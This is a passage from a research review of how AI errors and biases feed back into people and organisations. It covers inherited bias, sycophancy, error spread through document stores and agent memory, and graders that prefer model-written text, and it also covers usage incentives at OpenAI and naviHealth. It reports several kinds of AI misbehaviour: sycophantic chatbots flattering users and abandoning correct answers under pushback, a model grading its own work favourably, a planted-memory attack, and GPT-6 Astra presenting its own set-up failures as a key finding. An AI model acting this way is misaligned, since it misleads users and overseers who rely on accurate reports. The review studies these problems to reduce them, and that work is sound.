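| Classifier's | A person's | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People's | An AI's | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People's | A person's | 11% | 0.9 points, not significant |

Believing the partner was an AI made people about two to three times as likely to defer to it. What they learned over time depended on both the partner's answers and how the partner was described. But the classifier was about three times as biased as the human partners, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would learn less from an equally biased person.

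In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. They did 30 trials alone and 30 with each of three simple algorithms, again giving their own estimate first. One algorithm was always correct, one guessed about 25 points too high on average, and one made equally large errors in both directions. With the biased algorithm, people's own average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, it reached 5 points.

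The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and by 3.6 points in a longer follow-up with another 50 people. People learned about as much from the biased algorithm as from the accurate one, relative to where they started, but they believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers prompted it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. Participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% of the time after seeing them, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two groups had 100 participants in total, and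 Glickman and Sharot replicated the result in a follow-up.

The researchers call their finding a feedback loop, but none of their experiments completed one. The first measured how a bias passed from people to a model and from that model to other people. The second and third measured only the step from a model to people. To complete the loop, they would have had to train a new classifier on the last group's answers, whose bias had reached 11 points by the final block. They also don't know how long the learned bias lasts.

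### Errors that continue without the tool

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making a tool's errors after they stop using it. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples and wrong advice on the other ten, which all had 40% dark and 60% light cells.

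In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had the AI's advice misdiagnosed an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. The second experiment, with 199 people online, added a second phase without advice. People who had used the AI were wrong on 35% of the critical samples with its advice and 18% after the advice stopped. The group that never used it was wrong on 6% in the first phase and 5% in the second. Former users' answers on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells were also biased in the same direction as the AI's, by 0.37 standard deviations, so what they had learned extended beyond the ten samples.

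The third experiment, with 197 people, varied whether they worked with the AI first or alone first. Those who started with the AI were wrong on 37% of the critical samples, and on 33% when they then worked without it. Those who started alone were wrong on 7%, but this practice did not protect them, and they were wrong on 37% once the advice began.

Many participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used it said they had noticed errors, and in the third about 81% of participants did. In the first two experiments, but not the third, the people whom the AI misled most also tended to find it more helpful and accurate. If a developer collected ratings from users like those in the first two experiments, the highest would tend to come from people who had missed the AI's errors.

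The participants were volunteers doing an easy task, and the second phase followed the first within minutes. An experienced doctor might have firmer habits, but might also use the same tool for years.

One easy remedy is to warn people. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings with the same task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In one experiment, they told some participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Error rates on the critical samples were 13% and 20% respectively, compared with 29% for people told neither. The difference between the first two groups wasn't significant, and once the AI was off, none of the groups differed significantly. In a second experiment, a more general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors from about 30% to 17% while the AI was on, and from about 28% to 14% once it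 was off.

That result only partly held up when they repeated the experiment with 243 people. While the AI was on, the error rate was almost as high with the warning (32%) as without it (35%), compared with 4% in a group with no AI. After the AI was turned off, the rate was 15% in the warned group, 24% in the unwarned group and 6% in the group with no AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the inherited bias, because only the unwarned group still did significantly worse than the group with no AI. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the evidence that the warning helped is weaker than they suggest. The main finding, that people keep making the AI's errors after it is gone, did replicate, although the same researchers ran both studies.

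### Reviewing job applicants with biased advice

The University of Washington experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), studied a decision with more serious consequences. For each of several jobs, 528 people had four minutes to choose three of five applicants to interview. Four applicants were equally well qualified. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was clearly unsuitable, so a participant who avoided that applicant had to choose either two White applicants and one from the other group, or one White applicant and two from the other group.

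The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. In the moderate condition, the recommendations were as biased as those of three real language models that the researchers had used to rank CVs. In the severe condition, they always favoured one group. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | AI favoured White applicants | Participants favoured White applicants |
|---|---|---|
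| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | neither group | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards them | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Without AI advice, participants showed no significant preference. With moderately biased advice, their choices were as biased as the AI's. HR Dive quotes Wilson's summary that people accept an AI's biases unless the biases are obvious. When the bias was severe, participants resisted slightly but followed the advice about nine times in ten. The advice also influenced some people who said afterwards that it was poor or unimportant.

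Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking the test seemed to make them about 13% more likely to choose against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Because the qualified applicants were equally good, participants lost nothing by following the AI, and its recommendation was often the only obvious reason to prefer one applicant over another. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better applicant on an AI's advice. But in real hiring, recruiters often have to choose between people who look equally good. They also see one shortlist at a time, so they can't tell from it that an AI prefers White applicants 74% of the time. If an employer later trains its software on the people it hired, the software could learn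 the AI's preference from data recorded as human choices.

### How sycophantic answers affect users

A sycophantic model can mislead people even without a fixed bias, by strengthening whatever they already believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why this can happen even to a user who reasons well. The model picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and the user treats them as a fair sample.

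Suppose the true rule behind some numbers is "even" and a user suspects "multiples of four". Only half of all even numbers are multiples of four, so each multiple of four the user sees doubles the odds in favour of the wrong rule. Five such examples raise the odds from 1:1 to 32:1. Five random even numbers would have only a 1 in 32 chance of all fitting the wrong rule. In an experiment with a similar puzzle, people who saw random examples found the rule 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as people who used an ordinary chatbot.

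The effects extend to how people treat each other. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, 804 people read about an invented conflict, and the differences were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

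Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the final version of the study in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. According to The Decoder, neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor labelling the advice as AI-generated protected people from its influence. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the other model in the invented-conflict experiment was instructed to criticise the user politely. This weakens the comparison, because some of the difference may come from the criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one.

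Sycophantic chatbots have a similar effect on political attitudes. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes three experiments with 3,285 people and four language models. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* reports that disagreeable chatbots made people's attitudes less extreme and less certain. The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy, one-sided facts and validation. One-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme and certain, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. A developer who removed the validation but left the facts one-sided might therefore make the chatbot less enjoyable without making it much less harmful.

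Other studies have found smaller or opposite effects. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the "objective" version answered accurately 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the model without special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version. When 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, they changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they used. In a separate test with 198 people, the quality of their emails also improved by similar amounts across the versions.

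People rated the objective version 3.7 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.5. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any of the others. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward the less accurate versions, though Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or a colder tone. The two sycophantic versions rated no better than the ordinary model, so users' approval may stop rising once a chatbot is quite agreeable.

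In an experiment with 1,500 people, sycophantic advice on average moved people's choices away from their initial leanings, according to the abstract quoted by Human Progress. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted otherwise. The model flattered people and favoured arguments for their side, but perhaps its answers still included some points they hadn't considered. The study covered 30 kinds of decision in economics and the social sciences, so the effect of sycophancy may depend heavily on the question.

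Whether users notice sycophancy is also uncertain. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that none of the measurement studies they reviewed had examined how people perceive it. In the political experiments, participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. PsyPost reports that people in Cheng and colleagues' study often called the flattering models fair and honest.

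Some users notice when a chatbot is being sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions and found people testing ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas or comparing its answers with another chatbot's. Others wanted the affirmation, especially if they were isolated or dealing with trauma. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so we can't use these discussions to estimate how many users don't.

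### When human review damps a loop

One way to compare the experiments on biased advice is to ask what share of the model's bias people took on:

share = (people's bias with the model − their bias without it) / (model's bias − people's bias without it)

The share is 0 if people ignore the model and 100% if they end up as biased as it is.

| Task | Was the advice in view? | Share of the bias taken on |
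|---|---|---|
| Moving dots, main experiment | No | 8% |
| Choosing financial managers | No | 11% |
| Tissue samples, second experiment, AI off | No | 14% |
| Sad and happy faces, last block | No | 75% |
| Tissue samples, second experiment, AI on | Yes | 31% |
| Well-paid jobs, severe bias towards White applicants | Yes | 81% |
| Well-paid jobs, moderate bias towards White applicants | Yes | about 100% |

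Participants who reviewed tissue samples could see from the tissue when the AI's advice was wrong, and they rejected about two thirds of the wrong recommendations. The job applicants' CVs gave reviewers no reason to object, so review removed almost none of the AI's moderate bias. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but the contrast suggests that human review can weaken a feedback loop when each case contains evidence against the bad advice and the reviewer has time to look at it. Review is likely to pass the bias on when the options look equally good, or when the bias is visible only across many cases.

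With the tissue samples, human review removed most of the errors that the AI would have made alone, but people still made those errors about six times as often as they would have without the AI. Telling reviewers to distrust all advice isn't a good solution, because they would then lose the benefit of accurate advice, as in the dots experiment.

Whether a bias grows from one round to the next also depends on how much training enlarges it. In the faces experiment, the classifier made the bias about five times as large, and people adopted three quarters of the enlarged bias. Multiplying the two gives a loop gain of about 3.7 for a small bias. If the developer trained each new classifier only on the answers of people who had used the last one, the bias would grow quickly until it reached its maximum. When the labels were accurate apart from a small bias, the classifier didn't enlarge that bias.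 The gain would then be about 0.75, and the bias would level off or fade. These figures combine steps that the researchers measured separately, and people might respond differently to a classifier with a larger or smaller bias.

A developer can lower the gain by collecting some labels from people who haven't used the model. In the faces example, the gain would fall to about 1.9 if these people supplied half of the labels, and below 1 only if they supplied nearly three quarters. They would also have to avoid the model until they finished labelling, because Vicente and Matute's participants who first worked alone followed the wrong advice as often as everyone else once it appeared.

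## How model-written text spreads through an organisation

A model's error can spread through an organisation even if nobody retrains the model or adopts its bias. Someone files a document that contains the error, and a colleague or another model uses that document to write a new one. The new document may not mention the old one, so a reader who finds the same statement in both may take them for two independent sources.

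### From a case note to a decision

Social care files can span decades, and care services in Britain and the United States have begun to use language models to summarise them. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether such summaries treat men and women alike. Rickman took a London council's real notes on 617 older people, made a second version of each note with only the gender swapped, and had four models summarise both versions.

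Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, showed no significant differences. Gemma, a Google model from the same year, used words about physical health 5% more often for men than for women and words about mental health 8% more often. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. The average differences were modest, but some pairs of summaries differed greatly. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only health complications.

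Gemma mostly left things out of the women's summaries and seldom made things up about the men. Rickman checked all four models' summaries for medical terms that weren't in the original notes and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million checks. Omissions are hard to catch because every sentence in a summary can be true even when something is missing.

The study didn't measure whether anyone received less care. Both 2024 models were small by today's standards, and the notes were no longer than 500 words. However, the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 15 of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias found it.

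Suppose a council uses a model that behaves as Gemma did, and one of its clients, Mrs Green, has had a fall. The table shows how her summary moves through the council.

| Step | What passes on | What drops out | Who could catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case note | A fall, delirium and a chest infection | Nothing important | Mrs Green or her social worker |
| Summary | A fall and "health complications" | The diagnoses | The social worker, by comparing it with the note |
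| Shared store | The summary, under the social worker's name | The fact that a model wrote it | A records manager, if the software logs who wrote what |
| Retrieval | The summary, as the best match for a search about her needs | The original note, which ranks lower | The person searching, by opening the note |
| Report | "No major medical needs on file" | Any doubt about what the summary left out | The report's author, by asking for the evidence |
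| Decision | Low priority for home care | The facts that would have argued for more | The manager, a visiting assessor or her family |
| Record | "Assessed as low need" | Any link back to the summary | An auditor who reads the original note |

The summary was only vague. The report contains the first false statement, and its author could have written it in good faith.

The loop closes if someone reads the last entry at Mrs Green's next assessment. By then the report and the decision agree, so a new document based on both will look well supported. The manager can reject the report but has never seen the word "delirium". A home visit could interrupt the process because it brings in evidence from outside the file. Rickman expects such visits to soften a misleading first impression but thinks it optimistic to assume they would remove it entirely.

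### How errors build up in a document store

The same process can affect a whole store of documents. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 correct documents and its models add 200 a month. Of the new documents, 2% contain a new error, and nobody corrects or deletes anything. If new documents never repeat old errors, 48 of the 3,400 documents (1.4%) are wrong after a year.

Now suppose that each new document also draws on one stored document, picked at random, and repeats its error if it has one. Ignoring the few documents that would be wrong twice over, the share of wrong documents rises each month by

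2% × 200 / (number of documents in the store after that month)

The share of documents that are wrong rises by 0.33 percentage points in the first month and 0.12 in the twelfth. After a year, nearly 80 documents, or 2.3% of the store, are wrong.

The share of wrong documents cannot exceed 2% unless new documents inherit errors from the store. With inheritance, the loop gain is 1, because each new batch repeats errors at the store's full current rate and adds its own. The share then keeps rising towards 100%, but more and more slowly, because each batch makes up a smaller part of the store than the last.

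All the errors are in model-written documents, so the share grows faster if the search tool prefers those.

| What each new document draws on | Wrong after one year | Wrong after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the store | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Any stored document, with equal chance | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| Any stored document, but each model-written one is three times as likely as each original | 3.0% | 6.2% |
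| Model-written documents only | 4.3% | 8.3% |

The number of sources matters more than the preference does. If each new document draws on three randomly chosen stored documents and repeats any error in them, about 7% of the store is wrong after one year. But using several sources can also help, because a careful writer may notice that they disagree. The example also treats all errors as equal, although a wrong date in a lunch menu matters much less than a missing diagnosis.

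### Do search tools prefer model-written text?

Many assistants answer questions using a retriever, a program that looks up stored documents and passes them to a language model. Some retrievers rank a model-written passage above a human-written one with nearly the same meaning, a tendency researchers call source bias.

Researchers disagree about why retrievers favour model-written text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) lists three earlier explanations: that retrievers are built much like the models that write the text, that they favour predictable text, and that the passages they search differ from the ones they were trained on. It proposes a fourth, that the bias comes from the examples of relevant passages used in training. Superficial features of the writing help predict which passages count as relevant, so the retriever learns to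 favour those features, which model-written text tends to have.

A retriever can come to prefer either human-written or model-written text, depending on which it was trained on. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) trained a retriever called Contriever on a set of human-written passages and, separately, on model-written versions of them. On a scale where positive scores favour human text, Contriever scored +96 after training on the human-written passages and −50 after training on the model-written versions. Most of the other retrievers also came to prefer model-written text after training on it.

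This could create a second loop around the document store. If a company retrains its retriever on the store as model-written documents accumulate, the retriever would learn to prefer those documents, and new documents would draw on them more often. The paper warns of such a loop on the web but doesn't test it experimentally.

A retriever's preference between two passages does little harm if they have the same meaning. But if one leaves out information, as Mrs Green's summary did, the retriever may choose the version without the diagnoses.

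### Agents that learn from their own mistakes

An agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps) often keeps a memory of earlier tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested how this memory affects AgentDriver, an agent that plans routes for a car. When the agent stored its own imperfect plans, their errors became examples for later tasks, and it immediately did worse than a version whose memory contained the correct routes.

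*MemDoctor* (2026) planted false details in an assistant's memory and measured their effect on its answers. The false details raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points compared with a control, and 97% of those wrong answers quoted the altered record. Four fifths of the false details were still in memory when the conversation ended. The rate of wrong answers rose by 68 points when the assistant had no other evidence, but by 10 points when another record or a saved image still supported the right answer. The test used one model and only 20 scenes, but it suggests that keeping the original document available can prevent much of the harm from a bad summary of it.

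Deleting a bad entry from an agent's memory may not remove the error. Suppose a shopping agent wrongly concludes that customers always want the cheapest product and stores this as a rule. It then buys the cheapest product 50 times and stores a record of each purchase. If someone deletes the rule, the agent can infer it again from the 50 records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. The error is hard to find in the records because they accurately describe what the agent did.

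Their evidence for this is indirect. They found links between earlier and later lessons that fit the pattern, but they judged each lesson by how well the agent did on later tasks. A run of hard tasks could make several lessons look bad even if none caused the next.

They also measured how useful different kinds of memory were, using three test environments and three language models. After ten rounds of learning, agents that kept only records of past attempts succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks on average. Agents that kept only the lessons drawn from those records succeeded on 49.0%, and agents that kept both on 49.3%. Even agents with flawed memory did better than a basic agent that carried no memories from task to task, which averaged about 41%.

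### What happens when a model has to reconsider

Many systems pass an answer through several model calls, with one drafting and another checking or objecting. This can remove errors, but it also creates more chances for a correct answer to be replaced with a wrong one. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six models from 2024 and 2025 classify 200 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, with 100 of each.

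Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. When the next message contradicted the model, it changed its answer in 15.5% to 34% of cases, depending on the model. On average, 19.4% of all answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. Without any objection, asking the models to list reasons for and against before answering again still raised the share of reviews they called genuine by 6 percentage points.

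All six models became less accurate when they were contradicted, and their average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the reported changes in their answers should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, twice the reported drop. The task was also very hard (one model initially scored 51.5%), and people may also give way more easily on hard tasks.

Jittham tested a model in conversation with a scripted user. In a chain of agents, another model's mistaken criticism could take the place of the user's messages, but the experiment didn't include such a chain. The chain's final document would probably contain only the last answer, so a reader couldn't tell that the model had first given the right one.

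### Models that grade model-written text

Organisations also use models to grade, rank and approve text. Many models rate their own writing above writing by people, which makes them less reliable at catching errors. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) measured this preference in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 CVs that people wrote before language models were in wide use. For each CV, a model wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the document. The same model then compared the two summaries without the rest of the CV and picked the one it rated stronger.

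The researchers measured self-preference as

share of choices for the model's own summary − share of choices for the human one

After adjustment for length, tone, vocabulary and other measurable features of the text, GPT-4o scored 82 points, which means that it would choose its own summary over a comparable human one about 91% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B scored 79 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 72. Among the smaller models, Mistral 7B scored 28 and the smallest showed no significant preference for its own text.

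These adjustments can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the models may partly have been right to prefer their own. To check, Xu and colleagues had three people judge 30 pairs for each of three of the models. The models still tended to choose their own summary when the people preferred the human-written one, though the check was small.

"Self-preference" may be slightly misleading, because the models' preference for their own text over other models' text was much weaker. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than not. Much of the bias may therefore be a preference for the way language models write in general.

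In a simulated hiring process, a language model chose four finalists from ten CVs. Five CVs had summaries written by humans, and the other five were for the same candidates but had summaries written by the model. The CVs with model-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. Xu and colleagues suggest that a popular model's style could become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring as applicants learn what gets shortlisted, but they didn't simulate repeated rounds.

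Better models don't seem to solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and sometimes more so. Later that year, the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of model capabilities (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). A grader that favours model-written work may therefore still be choosing the weaker version.

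If the writer and the grader run on the same model, they may share mistaken beliefs and blind spots as well as a taste for a certain style. Suppose a writer produces 200 documents a month, four of them with an error, and a grader catches three quarters of the errors it can recognise. If the grader is independent and can recognise all four, one error a month gets through on average. If two of the four come from a misunderstanding that the grader shares, it misses both of those and a quarter of the rest, so an average of 2.5 get through. The grader's approval may also discourage anyone from checking those documents again.

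Even a grader built on a different model can miss an error if it checks the document against the same store. If the report on Mrs Green lists no major medical needs, the grader will check it against the summary in her file and mark it as accurate. To catch the error, the grader has to check the report against the original note.

### How much comes from real organisations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests. Rickman used real case notes, but no social worker acted on the summaries. The retrieval studies ranked passages from research datasets, the agents worked in simulated environments, and Xu and colleagues simulated the employer. None of these studies follows an error from one document to the next inside a working organisation and back to the model, so we have evidence for each step but not for how often the full sequence occurs.

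Epoch's tests come closer because they use its staff's real tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In an ordinary workplace, that finding might have gone into a report and then into the background reading for the next project. Epoch's staff were grading the work and traced the failures to the set-up, so the error went no further.

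There are probably few public cases of a complete chain, even if such chains are common. Organisations that find one have little reason to publish it, and those that don't record which documents their models wrote may never recognise one.

### Marking where a document came from

One remedy is to attach a record of origin to every document. The record would list the model that wrote the text, if any, the documents that the model drew on, and whoever checked the result. The best time to create it is when the model writes the document, because the software still has a list of what it retrieved.

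With such a record, a search tool can put original documents first. In the example of the 1,000 documents, if new ones drew only on the originals, the share of errors after a year would again be 1.4% instead of 2.3%. A reader can also see that two documents share a source and count them as one piece of evidence. When someone finds an error, they can list every later document that might contain it. Wang and colleagues use a similar method in their analysis, where each task record keeps the identifiers of the lessons the agent had in view, even after someone deletes the lessons. This shows which lessons could have influenced the agent, but not which ones did.

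The evidence for marking a text's origin is mostly indirect. In the *MemDoctor* experiment, planted errors did far less damage when the assistant could still reach other evidence, which a link to the original would provide. But none of these studies compared document stores with and without records of origin. A visible label alone may do little, since Cheng and colleagues found that telling people advice came from an AI didn't protect them from its influence. Labels also become vague when a person edits a model's draft or a model tidies up a person's.

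A grading model probably shouldn't be given a label saying whether a person or an AI wrote the text. When Xu and colleagues told models to ignore authorship and judge summaries only on quality, the models' preference for their own text fell from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3.

### Storing less

An organisation can also keep original records and discard a model's summaries of them and conclusions from them. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions of an agent. Both wrote lessons for the task at hand, but one stored them for later, while the other discarded them and worked out new ones from its records when needed.

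| Language model | Test environment | Success when the agent stored lessons | Success when it discarded them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Household tasks | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Online shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household tasks | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Online shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the lessons helped in all four comparisons, by between 3 and 28 points, and on average didn't require more model calls than the other kinds of memory. Pruning a store of lessons was less successful. AutoRefine, which scores entries and removes weak ones, did better than plain storage in one of six comparisons and worse in four, although it also differed from plain storage in other ways.

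For the council, this would mean keeping the social worker's note and writing a fresh summary whenever someone asks for one. An accidental error in one summary would then not carry over to the next, but a model that consistently plays down women's illnesses would probably do so again. The council would still have to store its reports and decisions, which can also contain the error. Storing fewer model-written documents helps too. If the company in the earlier example stored only 100 a month, 1.5% of its store would be wrong after a year instead of 2.3%.

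### Independent graders

Xu and colleagues also had three models vote on each pair of summaries. These were the original judge and two very small models with little or no preference for their own text. The bias fell from 82 to 30 points for GPT-4o, from 79 to 23 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 72 to 29 for DeepSeek-V3.

Most of this improvement could come from added noise. If the two small models had each picked a summary at random, they would have agreed with each other half the time, and their two votes would have settled the result whatever the main judge chose. The main judge would have decided only the other half, so GPT-4o's bias would have dropped to 41 points without any improvement in judgment. A noisy panel is also worse at identifying the stronger summary.

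An organisation would do better with a second grading model that is capable and different from the one that wrote the text. A model from another developer may not share the writing model's factual mistakes, but it may still favour model-written prose, as GPT-4o did with DeepSeek-V3's summaries. People should therefore judge at least some of the comparisons between human and model work, and do so before they see the grading model's verdict, since reviewers who see biased advice tend to adopt it.

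The grader also needs evidence from a source other than the writer. An organisation can test whether its grader uses such evidence by planting errors in a few reports and leaving the correct facts in the original notes. If the grader approves those reports, it isn't using the notes.

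## Incentives that keep harmful loops running

An organisation may know how to weaken a feedback loop and still leave it running. Fresh human labels, trial hires and independent graders cost money now, while the benefits come later and often go to people outside the organisation. Staff may also earn praise or bonuses for numbers the loop improves, such as ratings or daily users.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

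The standard economic model of this problem comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some of them much better than others. The worker decides how to divide the time. A bonus for the measured task makes the worker try harder overall, but it also draws effort away from the other tasks, and the loss can outweigh the gain. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when output is measured well and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

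Suppose a chatbot team can work on increasing usage or improving accuracy. Each hour on usage brings in $3,000 of subscriptions, and each hour on accuracy prevents errors that would cost $5,000. On a fixed salary, the team splits a 40-hour week evenly between the two. With a bonus for usage, it works 44 hours, all on usage.

| | Fixed salary | Bonus for usage |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on usage | 20 | 44 |
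| Hours on accuracy | 20 | 0 |
| Gain from usage | $60,000 | $132,000 |
| Gain from accuracy | $100,000 | $0 |
| Total | $160,000 | $132,000 |

The usage figures more than double, while the total value of the team's work falls by $28,000 a week. The shift is this extreme only because the team doesn't care which task it does. People who take pride in accurate answers would keep doing some of that work without a bonus.

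So far, the bonus is a mistake for the company, which would earn more by paying a salary. But suppose users bear $4,000 of every $5,000 in losses from errors. The company then gains $80,000 with the salary and $132,000 with the bonus, so it earns more with the bonus even though the bonus does more harm than good overall. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. This is a separate problem from poor measurement, and better measurement alone won't solve it.

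Under the model, the employer could weaken the usage bonus, find a measure of accuracy, or give responsibility for accuracy to a separate team whose pay doesn't depend on usage. A feedback loop makes accuracy harder to measure because the loop can distort the measure too. For example, a speech recogniser's score can improve because the customers it serves worst have left.

### Usage targets at OpenAI

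OpenAI began as a research organisation, and usage figures became important there only after ChatGPT's success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the change in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023 the company hired a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that this was controversial at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure, and it counted in favour of the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI launched and withdrew that month.

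The withdrawal didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to its late-March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. That version was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones, and the company didn't want to lose those gains. A harmful tendency can therefore persist because the same version also brings improvements that are easier to measure.

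A company can't tell from return visits alone whether someone comes back for help with a spreadsheet or because the chatbot keeps confirming a delusion. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, but a company can't treat heavy use as a sign that people are doing well.

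In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered people less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. OpenAI then estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

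OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company builds ChatGPT to help people reach their goals and watches whether they return because this shows that the product is useful. Her argument has some merit, because people do stop using tools that don't help them. The number of daily users can also grow without conversations becoming longer or more dependent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries show that managers connected a safety improvement with weak engagement and set a usage target at the same time, but not that anyone loosened a safeguard to meet the target.

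### Staff targets at naviHealth

A target can also put direct pressure on the people who are supposed to check a system's output. naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for several US insurers, and UnitedHealth, the largest, bought it in 2020. Its predictive program, nH Predict, compares a patient with records of six million others to estimate how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

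Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated naviHealth in 2023, in a series that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. Internal documents showed that naviHealth wanted its case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's predictions in 2022, and within less than 1% in 2023. If the program predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target was for them to stay no more than 101 days in total.

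Case managers ran the program, gathered the records and either asked for more care or recommended a denial to a physician, but they didn't make the final decision. Former case managers said that missing the length-of-stay target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing paperwork late. Supervisors also tracked how many of each case manager's patients appealed.

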